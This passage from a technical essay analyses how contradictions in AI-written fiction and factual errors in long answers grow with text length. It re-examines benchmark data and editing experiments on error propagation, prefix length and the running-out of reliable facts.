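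Let *t* be the factor by which errors grow when length doubles. The expected totals are then in the ratio 1 : *t* : *t*². Numbering the columns 0, 1 and 2, the average column number of the 32 errors is (8 + 2 × 20)/32 = 1.5. The best-fitting *t* gives the same average:

(*t* + 2*t*²) / (1 + *t* + *t*²) = 1.5.

This simplifies to *t*² − *t* − 3 = 0, so *t* = 2.30 and the exponent is log₂ 2.30 = 1.20. The fitted totals are 3.7, 8.6 and 19.7, close to the observed 4, 8 and 20.

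The Poisson formula gives a standard error of 0.37 for the exponent, but it doesn't account for variation between prompts. The estimate falls to 0.75 without prompt A and rises to 1.64 without prompt B. The jackknife, a method related to the bootstrap, measures this variation by leaving out each prompt in turn, and is short enough to do by hand. It gives a standard error of 0.61 and a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.4.

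These data are therefore compatible with all three invented writers. If other prompts varied as much, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 300 prompts. With a larger sample, researchers should also check whether one exponent fits the whole range of lengths. Here the exponent is 1 between the first two lengths and 1.32 between the last two, but there are too few errors for that difference to be meaningful.

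### Where in the text the errors surface

The position of errors within each story provides separate evidence about growth. If the error count up to any point in a text is proportional to the number of words so far to the power *b*, the errors sit on average at a fraction

*b* / (*b* + 1)

of the way through. A steady writer's errors average 50%, and the average for an exponent of 2 is 67%. The second figure also follows from the pair-counting argument. Two points placed at random divide a text into three parts of equal average length, so the earlier point falls on average at one third and the later at two thirds.

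Li and colleagues report where the original fact and the passage contradicting it appear for seven error subtypes. For six of them, the original fact comes on average between 20% and 24% of the way through the story, and the contradicting passage between 34% and 49%. Both are much earlier than they would be if the pairs were placed at random.

The published average positions make contradictions look slightly earlier than they are. For geographical contradictions, the average position is 20.4% for the fact and 39.2% for the contradicting passage, a difference of 18.8 points, but the average distance between the two passages is 31.0 points. The difference and the distance would be equal if the contradicting passage always came second, so in some pairs the passage labelled as the contradiction must come first. The average position of the later passage is half the sum of the two positions and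 the distance, or (20.4 + 39.2 + 31.0)/2 = 45.3%. The table gives the corrected position for all seven subtypes and the exponent each one implies.

| Subtype | Contradicting passage, as published | Later passage, corrected | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute time | 48.9% | 50.6% | 1.02 |
| Geography | 39.2% | 45.3% | 0.83 |
| Quantities | 40.6% | 43.9% | 0.78 |
| Core rules of the story's world | 39.4% | 43.3% | 0.76 |
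| Characters' memories | 38.2% | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Names | 34.4% | 39.7% | 0.66 |
| Narrative perspective | 12.2% | 15.3% | 0.18 |

The paper describes contradictions as clustering between 40% and 60% of the way through. Only two of the seven published averages lie in that range, but five of the corrected ones do. Except for perspective confusions, the corrected positions suggest that errors accumulate at a steady or slightly slowing rate within a story. Perspective confusions mostly occur near the start. For GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, their average position is within the first 2% of the text.

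Figures for single models are less reliable. GPT-5's contradictions about absolute time average 90.6%, which would suggest very rapid growth, but this average may be based on only a handful of cases. GPT-5's error density in the timeline and plot category implies only about 43 errors in all 1,990 stories, spread over six subtypes.

The early positions may mean that models really do make more of these errors early on. Stories tend to introduce names, ages and rules near the beginning, and each new detail is a chance to get something wrong. Contradictions can't occur until there is something to contradict, so if a writer made errors at a steady rate, their average position should if anything be a little above 50%, which makes the early clustering more notable.

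Another possible explanation is that the judge overlooks late errors. Suppose a steady writer's errors are spread evenly, and the judge's recall declines in a straight line from the beginning of the story to the end. For the reported errors to average 43% of the way through, recall at the end would have to be about 40% of what it was at the start. That is a large drop within one story, but it is possible. A decline like this can't reconcile an exponent of 2 with the 43% average, because even if recall fell to zero at the end, the reported errors would still average 50% of the way through.

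The judge may also report only the first occurrence of a repeated mistake. If a character has the wrong eye colour at two random points in a story, the first is on average a third of the way through, although the average position of the two mistakes is halfway.

Planting errors evenly through a set of stories would help separate these readings. If the planted errors that the judge finds are, on average, halfway through the story, then missed later errors alone don't explain why natural errors cluster early. The published test of ConStory-Checker breaks down recall by category but not by position.

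The positions are also percentages, so they group the middle of a 3,000-word story with the middle of a 10,000-word one. A regression can use actual word positions instead. Researchers divide each text into windows of, say, 1,000 words, count the errors whose later passage falls in each window, and regress the count on the logarithm of the number of words before the window, with a separate adjustment for each text. The slope is *b* − 1 because the marginal error rate is proportional to length to the power *b* − 1. Researchers have to leave out the first window because no words come before it. The ending may also need its own adjustment.

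When a task has a single correct answer, a program can check every position without a judge. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests more than 50 models this way on six kinds of generated task, including mathematics, logic, code and translation. In matrix multiplication, for instance, every entry must match exactly, so writing 13 or −135 instead of 135 counts as an error.

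Amit and colleagues also altered individual entries earlier in the answer to separate the effect of previous mistakes from the effect of length. They found that accuracy declines as the preceding answer gets longer, then levels off. When the error rate rises and levels off in this way, the exponent is above 1 at first and returns towards 1 in longer texts. A single power law fitted to short outputs would then predict too many errors in long ones. This pattern may not apply to fiction, since calculations have no characters or plot, but it can't result from a judge becoming less reliable as the text gets longer. Unfaithful statements in long summaries also tend to come late, unlike the contradictions in ConStory-Bench.

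## How contradictions grow with length in different models

For stories of up to about 10,000 words, the published results come mainly from ConStory-Bench, which covers many models. They are compatible with contradictions growing in proportion to length or somewhat more slowly. Wan and Chen tested two models on stories of up to 100,000 words and found that contradictions grew slightly faster than the text, with most of the extra growth early on.

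### The ConStory-Bench results

Li and colleagues made their 2,000 prompts by having o4-mini turn each story from a set drawn from seven public collections into a request for 8,000 to 10,000 words. The prompts cover four tasks. In generation (751 prompts), the model gets little more than an idea, such as a dog used to table scraps that has to go on a strict diet. In continuation (432), it gets the opening of a story, in expansion (422) a fairly complete plot, and in completion (395) a beginning and an ending. The 19 error types include changed names and ages, journeys that take too long, magic that breaks its own rules, and a narrator who switches from "I" to "he".

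Generation had the highest error density of the four tasks for 21 of the 33 models and writing systems tested. GPT-5 was an exception, with 0.188 errors per 10,000 words on completion and 0.11 on generation.

The table shows some contrasting systems. DOME is a program that has a model write from an outline it revises along the way, using a database of facts from earlier chapters. The last two columns give each category's share of the reported errors.

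| System | Mean density | Mean length in words | Mean count | Factual detail | Timeline and plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 54% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 51% | 32% |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 | 25% | 45% |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 | 59% | 29% |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 41% | 40% |

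Errors of factual detail, such as mismatched names, numbers and appearances, are the most common kind for 15 of the 21 systems in the paper's main table. Timeline and plot errors are the most common for the other six. The checker misses style errors more often than other kinds, so style errors probably make up a larger share of the total than reported.

Li and colleagues conclude that errors increase approximately linearly with length "across models", but the supporting figure shows only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. As explained above, the correlations they cite can't distinguish linear growth from moderately faster or slower growth.

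Of the nine systems that average more than 5,000 words, eight have a contradiction density below 0.7, while none of the four that average less than 2,000 words does. The models that write long stories are mostly better models, so this comparison doesn't show that writing more makes a model more consistent.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. The main table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a density of 0.305 and a mean length of 5,584 words, but the table of results by task gives 0.302 and 5,091. The second table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is missing from the main table, with a density of 0.305 and a mean length of 5,504 words. The main table may therefore show Flash's results under Pro's name, with one digit mistyped. This hardly affects the ranking. The discrepancy for DeepSeek-R1 is more serious. Its mean length is 680 words in one table and 1,391 in another, and the lower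 figure can't be right because about 95% of its stories have more than 1,000 words. If its density of 3.419 was calculated from the wrong word counts, it is much too high.

### A low density is not a low exponent

If errors follow a power law, the expected number in a text of *w* words is

*A* · (*w* / 10,000)ᵇ.

*A*, the number of errors in a 10,000-word text, sets the level of the curve, and *b* is the length exponent. A single average density gives some information about the level but none about *b*.

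Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for example, have almost the same pooled density, 0.41 and 0.40, but DeepSeek's stories are less than half as long. At Claude's average length, DeepSeek's density would be about 0.62 if its exponent were 1.5, and about 0.26 if it were 0.5. DeepSeek could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than Claude at equal length, and we can't tell which from the averages.

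For most practical purposes, a model's overall density of contradictions matters more than a small difference in exponent. GPT-5's pooled density is about a quarter of Claude's. If GPT-5's exponent were higher by 0.5, the two densities would be equal once the texts were 16 times as long, but if it were higher by only 0.1, the texts would have to be about a million times as long. With an exponent of 1.1, a text ten times as long has a density about 26% higher, which is noticeable in a novel but smaller than many differences between models.

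### From 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen measured error density at four lengths with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model wrote chapter by chapter in two ways. With a rolling summary, the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter and sees only that summary, the prompt and the outline when it writes the next chapter. With state tracking, it updates a structured record of characters, events and unresolved plot threads. The judge counted contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words.

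| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Exponent, 10,000 to 100,000 | Exponent, 20,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, rolling summary | 9.17 | 10.92 | 11.46 | 11.82 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Luna, rolling summary | 6.65 | 8.97 | 9.10 | 9.37 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek, state tracking | 6.39 | 8.35 | 8.91 | 7.24 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Luna, state tracking | 6.83 | 7.70 | 7.69 | 7.22 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

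The first four columns of numbers give instances per 10,000 words. Each exponent *b* describes how the total error count grows with length. It can be calculated from these densities and the average story lengths, because the marginal error rate is proportional to length to the power *b* − 1.

With a rolling summary, about two thirds of DeepSeek's rise in contradiction density and 85% of Luna's come between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The judge's window also changes between these lengths, from the whole story, including the opening, to only the second half. If a writer made no contradictions in the first 2,000 words and then made them at a constant rate, the density would be 25% higher in the second window than in the first and would not rise further. The actual increases are 19% for DeepSeek and 35% for Luna, so the change of window could explain most or all of these increases. The more detailed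 planning of the longer stories may also contribute.

A single power law fits these results badly. If the number of errors grew as length to the power b, the last 10,000 words of a 20,000-word story would contain 2ᵇ − 1 times as many errors as a complete 10,000-word story. The first two densities then give b = 1.13 for DeepSeek and 1.23 for Luna. With these exponents, the density at the end of a 100,000-word novel would be 13.9 for DeepSeek and 13.8 for Luna, but the judge found 11.8 and 9.4. The error rate seems to rise early and then almost level off.

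Chance could account for the small rise after 20,000 words. Wan and Chen report a standard deviation of 4.3 between DeepSeek's rolling-summary stories at 10,000 words, and their confidence intervals suggest that stories vary about one and a half times as much at 100,000. On those assumptions, DeepSeek's exponent of 1.11 over the full range has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is clearly above 1. The exponent from 20,000 words upwards is 1.05, with a standard error of about 0.05, so it is not clearly above 1.

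Part of the later rise also comes from abandoned plot elements, the only error type that the judge checks for across the whole story. They account for about half of the increase after 20,000 words for DeepSeek with a rolling summary, and for all of it for Luna, where the density of the other 18 types falls from 7.78 to 7.43. Without abandoned plot elements, the exponents between 20,000 and 100,000 words are 1.03 for DeepSeek and 0.97 for Luna, so errors grow roughly in proportion to length.

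### Which contradictions become more frequent

These totals hide opposite trends. The next table gives densities for seven error types in the rolling-summary stories.

| Error type | DeepSeek, 10,000 words | DeepSeek, 100,000 words | Luna, 10,000 words | Luna, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters' memories | 1.18 | 2.09 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Names | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Geography | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
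| Appearance | 0.89 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Quantities | 1.56 | 1.72 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Causal logic | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Core rules of the story's world | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Memory contradictions, in which a character forgets a friend or recalls a past that never happened, have exponents of about 1.25 for DeepSeek and 1.42 for Luna. Both models also confuse names more often per word as the text gets longer, but they break the world's basic rules less often. This is probably because the rules are often in the prompt and outline, which the model receives every time it writes a chapter. Details that first appear in a chapter can reach later chapters only through the summary.

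One of Luna's 100,000-word novels, for example, is about a videotape that is dangerous only to people born after a certain date, so the characters' birth dates matter. In chapter 13, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. A later summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. The judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters, most of them about birth dates, ages and personal histories.

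The growth curve therefore depends on how the model keeps track of its story. At 10,000 words, Luna has nearly the same error density with state tracking as with the summary. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.69 fewer errors per 10,000 words with state tracking to 1.01 fewer with the summary. At 100,000 words, state tracking has 2.15 fewer errors per 10,000 words, with an interval from 0.85 to 3.47. A comparison at 10,000 words alone would have missed this difference. Luna's gap still starts near zero and grows with length when Wan and Chen use only the 50 prompts that appear at every length, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain it.

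Wan and Chen tested single responses only at 10,000 words, where DeepSeek had a density of 9.29, almost the same as with a rolling summary. The exponents may not apply to longer single responses.

### Falling densities between 3,000 and 12,000 words

The length experiment in *ConWriter* suggests that contradictions grow more slowly than text length. Li and colleagues had nine models write directly from the same 20 prompts, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Error density was lower at 12,000 words than at 3,000 for seven of the nine models. The error totals in the table are approximate because they are the published densities multiplied by the average lengths.

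| Model | Density at 3,000 words | Density at 12,000 words | Errors in 20 stories, at 3,000 and 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 1.39 | 0.41 | 9 and 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.66 | 10 and 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 6 and 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.25 | 3 and 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3 and 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2 and 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 2 and 5 |
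| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 and 8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.08 | 0 and 2 |

No single model made enough errors to estimate its exponent reliably, but the nine models together made about 36 errors at the shorter length and 68 at the longer one. Some models overshot the lower minimum, so the longer set contains about 3.6 times as many words rather than four. A constant error rate would have produced about 129 errors at the longer length. The common exponent is about 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8 if errors are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because all the models wrote from the same prompts.

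This doesn't necessarily mean that models become more careful as they write. The original prompts call for plots that fill 8,000 to 10,000 words. The story about the dog, for example, needs scenes at the vet's office and at mealtimes, and an overnight crisis. A 3,000-word version has to fit all of them into about a third of the space, so it may contain more names, events and dates per page.

False alarms could also produce the whole effect. Suppose the models make errors at a constant rate, but the judge raises one false alarm in every eight stories, whatever their length. Each set of 180 stories then has about 23 false alarms. At a constant error rate, about 13 real errors in the shorter stories would mean about 45 in the longer ones, which gives the observed totals of 36 and 68. This rate of false alarms is plausible for this judge. In the test with planted errors, 72 of its reports on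 200 stories matched no planted error. Some of those were probably real mistakes, but if only a third were false alarms, that would still be about one in every eight stories.

The judge's recall may also have fallen, although it would have to drop by almost half between 3,000 and 12,000 words to explain the result. With so few errors per story, someone could check all 104 reports by hand, which would at least show how much false alarms contribute.

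### LongWeave's falling scores

*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with fixed requirements for each text, shows a much clearer decline. It tested 23 models on seven tasks with target lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (8,000 tokens is roughly 6,000 English words). The tasks include writing a biography from a list of facts, answering questions about a sales table in a report, and simulating a machine that changes state at every step. The researchers created the correct answers together with the tasks, so a program or a judge can check each requirement separately.

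DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, scored 63.9 out of 100 at 1,000 tokens and 42.3 at 8,000. GPT-4o fell from 56.2 to 25.0, and o3-mini from 62.1 to 30.7. If the score were the percentage of requirements met, and the number of requirements grew in proportion to length, DeepSeek-R1's failures would grow as length to the power of about 1.23. A model that failed at a constant rate would have an exponent of 1 and the same score at every length.

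However, the scores also include penalties for missing the target length, and many combine several measures so that one bad result lowers the whole score. The input also grows with the output. A longer sales report comes with a larger table and more questions, so part of the decline may come from the longer input.

Xiao and colleagues classified the failures in 1,400 outputs by Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, and most weren't contradictions or false statements. In the most common type, at 30.4%, the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. In another 17.0%, it never finished its reasoning and left too little room for the answer. In 14.0%, it strayed from the instructions for a step-by-step task as the output got longer, which is the type closest to error accumulation. Only 2.2% were invented facts. LongWeave is therefore good evidence that long tasks are harder to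 complete, but weak evidence about how fast contradictions grow.

### Why densities of 0.5 and 9 can't be compared

The judge largely determines the level of a published curve. ConStory-Bench and *ConWriter* both use o4-mini with the original ConStory-Checker procedure, and they get similar results for similar models. Qwen3-32B has a pooled density of 0.43 in ConStory-Bench and a density of 0.37 in *ConWriter*'s 12,000-word stories. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has a density of 0.40 in ConStory-Bench, and the closely related DeepSeek-V3.2 has a density of 0.37 in *ConWriter*.

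DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stories from open-ended prompts have 1.3 errors per 10,000 words in *ConWriter* and 9.3 in Wan and Chen's study, which used a different judge.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect the measured density of contradictions. When Wan and Chen's judge read the same 10,000-word stories with and without the window marker, it reported nearly three times as many contradictions with the marker, and about the same share of its reports were correct. This doesn't show how the original ConStory-Checker instructions would perform.

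ConStory-Checker's known recall is too high to explain the rest of the difference. It found 55% of planted errors, so if it found natural errors at the same rate, correcting for the ones it missed would less than double its densities. Either it misses a much larger share of natural errors than of planted ones, or many of the reports from Wan and Chen's judge are duplicates or describe things that o4-mini doesn't classify as errors. Both are probably true to some extent.

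No fixed factor converts one scale into the other. In *ConWriter*'s 12,000-word stories, DOME's density with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 12% higher than that of direct writing. In Wan and Chen's 10,000-word stories, DOME's density is 16.77, which is 80% higher than that of direct writing. But the two teams almost certainly ran different versions of DOME, because Wan and Chen's made about 3,500 calls to the model per story and *ConWriter*'s made about 32.

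None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. Even a much lower error density for one of those models would be hard to interpret unless the same judge, with the same instructions, also read stories by one of the older models. Researchers would also need the newer model's stories at several lengths to find out whether its errors grow more slowly.

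## Factual errors in longer answers, and experiments on the cause

Factual errors become more frequent per word as answers get longer, at least over the first few hundred words. Researchers know more about the causes of these errors than about the causes of contradictions in novels, because they can change one statement in a short answer, let the model continue, and check everything that follows. The main possible causes are error propagation, the length of the preceding text, and facts exhaustion, and experiments support different causes in different tasks.

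### Precision from 100 to 500 words

When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, were more accurate, but their precision also fell, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

A drop of four points sounds minor, but the share of wrong facts in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of facts per word stays constant, a 500-word biography contains 5 × 9.5/5.5, or about 8.6, times as many errors as a 100-word one. The length exponent is then

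ln 8.6 / ln 5 ≈ 1.34.

For the other subjects it is about 1.30, although their share of wrong facts is only a third as high.

Most of the increase comes early. In the biographies, the exponent is about 1.50 between 100 and 200 words and 1.22 between 200 and 500. If each longer biography were simply the shorter one with more text added, 5.5% of the facts in the first 100 words would be wrong, 10.1% in the next 100 and 10.6% in the last 300. Extending the overall exponent of 1.34 to longer texts would be risky. It predicts that 21% of the facts in a 5,000-word biography are wrong, but if the error rate in the added text stayed at 10.6%, the overall rate would be about 10.5%.

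Facts in the first sentence of a biography are unusually likely to be correct, because that sentence tends to give the person's birth date, nationality and occupation. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence passed the check, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in all sentences after the first. This raises the precision of short biographies, because the first sentence makes up more of the text. But it can't fully explain a precision of 94.5% for 100-word biographies, because 59% of their facts would have to be in the first sentence. The later sentences of a short biography must also contain facts that are more likely to be correct than those in the later sentences of a long one.

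Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, found that other models were also more accurate early in a text. They grouped the sentences of 183 ChatGPT biographies, whose facts people had already checked, by relative position. Later sentences had a larger share of unsupported claims. They then used an automatic checker to test models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and found that precision was highest at the beginning.

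For Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, precision hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims rose considerably towards the end. This can happen if the later parts contain more claims. In that case, the number of facts per word is not constant, as was assumed, and precision alone understates how fast errors accumulate. The grouping might also contribute, if the counts are totals for each fifth of the text. Tu and colleagues define a sentence's position as its number divided by the number of sentences, so in a six-sentence biography the last fifth contains two sentences and every other fifth contains one.

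### Whether a false statement leads to more false statements

Zhao and colleagues first looked for error propagation in the order of the errors. They marked each supported fact in an answer with 0 and each error with 1, and calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the value at one position matches the value *k* positions later:

*r*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)².

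Here *x*ₜ is the value for fact number *t* and *x̄* is the average over the answer. In GPT-4o's biographies, the coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and not significantly above zero for facts further apart. For neighbouring facts, it was about the same for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhao and colleagues describe the effect as weak and short-lived. It is certainly short-lived, but when errors are rare, a low correlation can mean a large change in risk. If 9.5% of facts are wrong and the correlation is 0.1, the chance of an error is about 19% right after another error and 9% after a correct fact. The total number of errors is still only about 11% higher than if every fact had the lower risk, and the length exponent stays the same. Some of the correlation may not be propagation, since one mistake can make several neighbouring atomic facts false.

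The calculation can also miss an early error that raises the error rate for the rest of the answer, because it subtracts each answer's own average, which rises too.

An experiment with edited biographies avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each biography, made part of it false, and had GPT-4o continue from both versions. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

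| Text checked | Precision with the original first sentence | Precision with the falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening did not lead to more errors later in the text. The edited biographies were slightly shorter, with 58.6 facts after the first sentence instead of 60.4, so they contained about 5.2 later errors on average instead of 5.6. But Ford's films don't depend on his exact date of birth, so the experiment is weaker evidence about errors that later statements build on, such as naming the wrong profession.

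A different test seems to show much stronger propagation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* covers 16 fairly small models and 600 long questions, each asking for five facts about one topic. The next answer was right 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, compared with 57% after four right answers in a row. The paper calls this momentum and attributes it to errors and successes reinforcing themselves.

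Differences in topic difficulty could also explain these figures. Half of the topics come from frequently viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly on one half and 20% on the other, and no answer influences the next. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly from the easier half, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the next is right about 24% of the time. The observed momentum could therefore occur even if errors don't propagate. To find out whether one error causes another, researchers have to change the earlier answers.

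### Editing the answer in a task with exact solutions

Amit and colleagues did this with SALT, their benchmark of tasks in which every item has one correct value. Before editing anything, they saw a strong association between earlier errors and later ones. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Part of this association could come from hard problems and weak models. SALT also compares items by position, so if a model leaves one out, all the later ones shift and most count as wrong.

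The experiment used the simplest task, in which the model reads a string of DNA letters and replaces each with its partner: A with T, C with G, and vice versa. The answers average about 97 letters. Each correct letter depends on a single letter in the prompt, so editing one part of the answer never changes what is correct in another. The models got only 37.8% of the letters right on average.

The experiment works as follows:

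1. The researchers choose a position in an answer that a model has already written.
2. They keep the prompt and the number of preceding letters the same, but replace some correct letters with wrong ones, or some wrong letters with correct ones.
3. The model writes the letter at the chosen position again.
4. They compare the result with what the same model does at the same position after its unedited answer.

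The analysis covers 51,260 predictions, including 4,910 with an unedited prefix. The table gives percentage-point changes in the chance that the next letter is right. The last three columns adjust for edits in the other row.

| Letters edited | Effect of 10 points more correct letters | Same, adjusted | Average effect of corrections, adjusted | Average effect of added errors, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
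| Anywhere in the prefix | +4.2 | +3.7 | +8.3 | −21.4 |
| The last ten letters | +2.9 | +1.9 | +2.5 | −16.4 |

In this task, earlier errors cause later ones, and errors far back in the answer matter as well as recent ones. Adding errors has a larger effect than removing them. But the added errors are random, and a model's own mistakes may have different effects.

Even propagation this strong need not make errors grow ever faster, because the effect depends on the share of earlier letters that are wrong, not their number. Suppose a model gets 5% of letters wrong after a perfect prefix, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of earlier letters that are wrong adds 3.7 points to that rate. The error rate *e* then settles where *e* = 5% + 0.37*e*, at about 7.9%. That is 1.6 times the rate without propagation, but once the rate has settled, the number of errors grows in proportion to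 length. The measured effect is not linear, so the real multiplier could differ.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

Editing is harder with ordinary questions, because replacing a false statement also changes what the model can say next. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) gave three models 200 questions about obscure facts and selected 111 answers in which at least one later claim built on a wrong fact. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and had the model continue. As a control, they did the same with a different wrong fact.

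With the correct fact, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop is not strong evidence that the first error caused the others. Among the 97 answers for which the model refused neither continuation, 45.4% had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one. This difference is well within chance, and a rough 95% interval puts the correct fact's advantage at no more than about 5 percentage points.

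Even when Sadi and colleagues asked each question separately, only 2 of the 111 responses were right, so the models didn't know the answers to begin with. With familiar facts, models may still stick to a mistake they can recognise, as described earlier.

The drop from 92.5% to 48.1% is also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately chose answers that nearly all had later errors, so almost any fresh continuation would be likely to have fewer. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that the model happens to produce less often after a new beginning. Restating the original wrong fact in other words would have helped to measure this. The continuations had a median length of under 30 words, so the experiment can't show whether an effect lasts through a long text.

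### How dependence between items could explain the disagreement

The amount of editing differs greatly between the experiments, but it doesn't fully explain why their results differ. The falsified opening in the biographies lowered precision in the first sentence by 14 points. If the biographies had responded as the DNA answers did, precision in the second sentence would have fallen by about 5 points, but it fell by only 0.5.

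A more promising explanation is how much each item depends on the earlier ones. Most facts in a biography can be right or wrong independently, so a model that gets Ford's birthday wrong can still name the right films. In Sadi and colleagues' answers, the later claims elaborate on the first, so changing the first fact changes what the later claims are about, whether or not the new fact is true.

This explanation fits the DNA task less well, because the letters don't depend on one another in meaning. Earlier letters may still affect how the model produces later ones. To write the 60th letter, the model has to find the 60th letter of the input, and it could keep its place by matching its recent output against the input. Many wrong letters in the output would make that harder. They may also act as examples of a different rule. Amit and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish between these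 possibilities.

A false statement can strongly influence a later statement about exactly the same fact. In another experiment, Sadi and colleagues planted a falsehood, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, in a 31-line text and then asked models about that fact. Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023, repeated the falsehood in 95.5% of cases, even though it had answered most of the questions correctly without the text. Mamba-2.8B, trained on the same data but with a different internal design, did so in 76.3%. These rates overstate how readily the models repeat false statements, because the examples in the prompt directed them to answer only from the text.

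A direct test would introduce two kinds of factual errors into the same biographies. Changing a birth date by a year should affect later statements about age but not the list of films. Changing the person's profession should affect far more. If later errors increased with the number of statements that depend on the altered fact, that would explain much of the disagreement.

### The length of the preceding text

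A longer prefix could cause errors even if everything in it is true, because the model has more text to process. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the fixed 200-word section about a person's career. Its precision was 92.50% when it followed 100 words on the person's early life and 92.26% when it followed about 400. After a section on personal life, its precision was 92.49% with about 150 preceding words and 92.79% with about 450. Each figure comes from three runs, and none of the differences is significant.

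The longer opening sections presumably contained more errors, since they had several times as many facts. The precision of the career section still remained stable, which is further evidence that errors in biographies don't spread to other topics.

In the DNA task, length seems to matter a great deal. After adjusting for the share of earlier errors, Amit and colleagues estimate that accuracy falls by 43 points as the preceding answer gets longer, with 95% of the drop in the first 67 letters. They didn't assign lengths at random, so this is an association rather than a measured effect of length. They describe the drop as bounded, and regard the correctness of the preceding answer as the main influence on later errors.

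The size of the drop makes that ranking doubtful. With a completely correct prefix, their model predicts an accuracy of 92% at the start of the answer and only about 23% in the longest answers. Guessing among four letters would give 25%. The curve may level off only because the language models' accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. If so, a task where accuracy can fall further might show a longer decline.

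### Running out of reliable facts

To test their third explanation, facts exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues kept each answer at about 400 words and varied how many topics it covered. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about the person's career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two answers that each covered both topics in 200 words apiece, in opposite orders.

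Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher with two topics for every pair tested. It rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life.

In both cases, writing twice as much about a topic raised the share of wrong facts by about 19%. This corresponds to a length exponent of about 1.25, close to the 1.22 for complete biographies between 200 and 500 words. Facts exhaustion is therefore large enough to explain the whole increase over that range, which supports the hypothesis more strongly than the small difference in precision suggests.

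However, the checker could also partly explain this result, because it can reject details that are true but obscure. A model that has to write 400 words about someone's childhood may include more such details. Zhao and colleagues also point out that they can't directly observe which facts the model has learned.

One of the paper's examples doesn't quite fit the hypothesis. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The 100-word version gives February 2010 as the start of that term, so the model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment.

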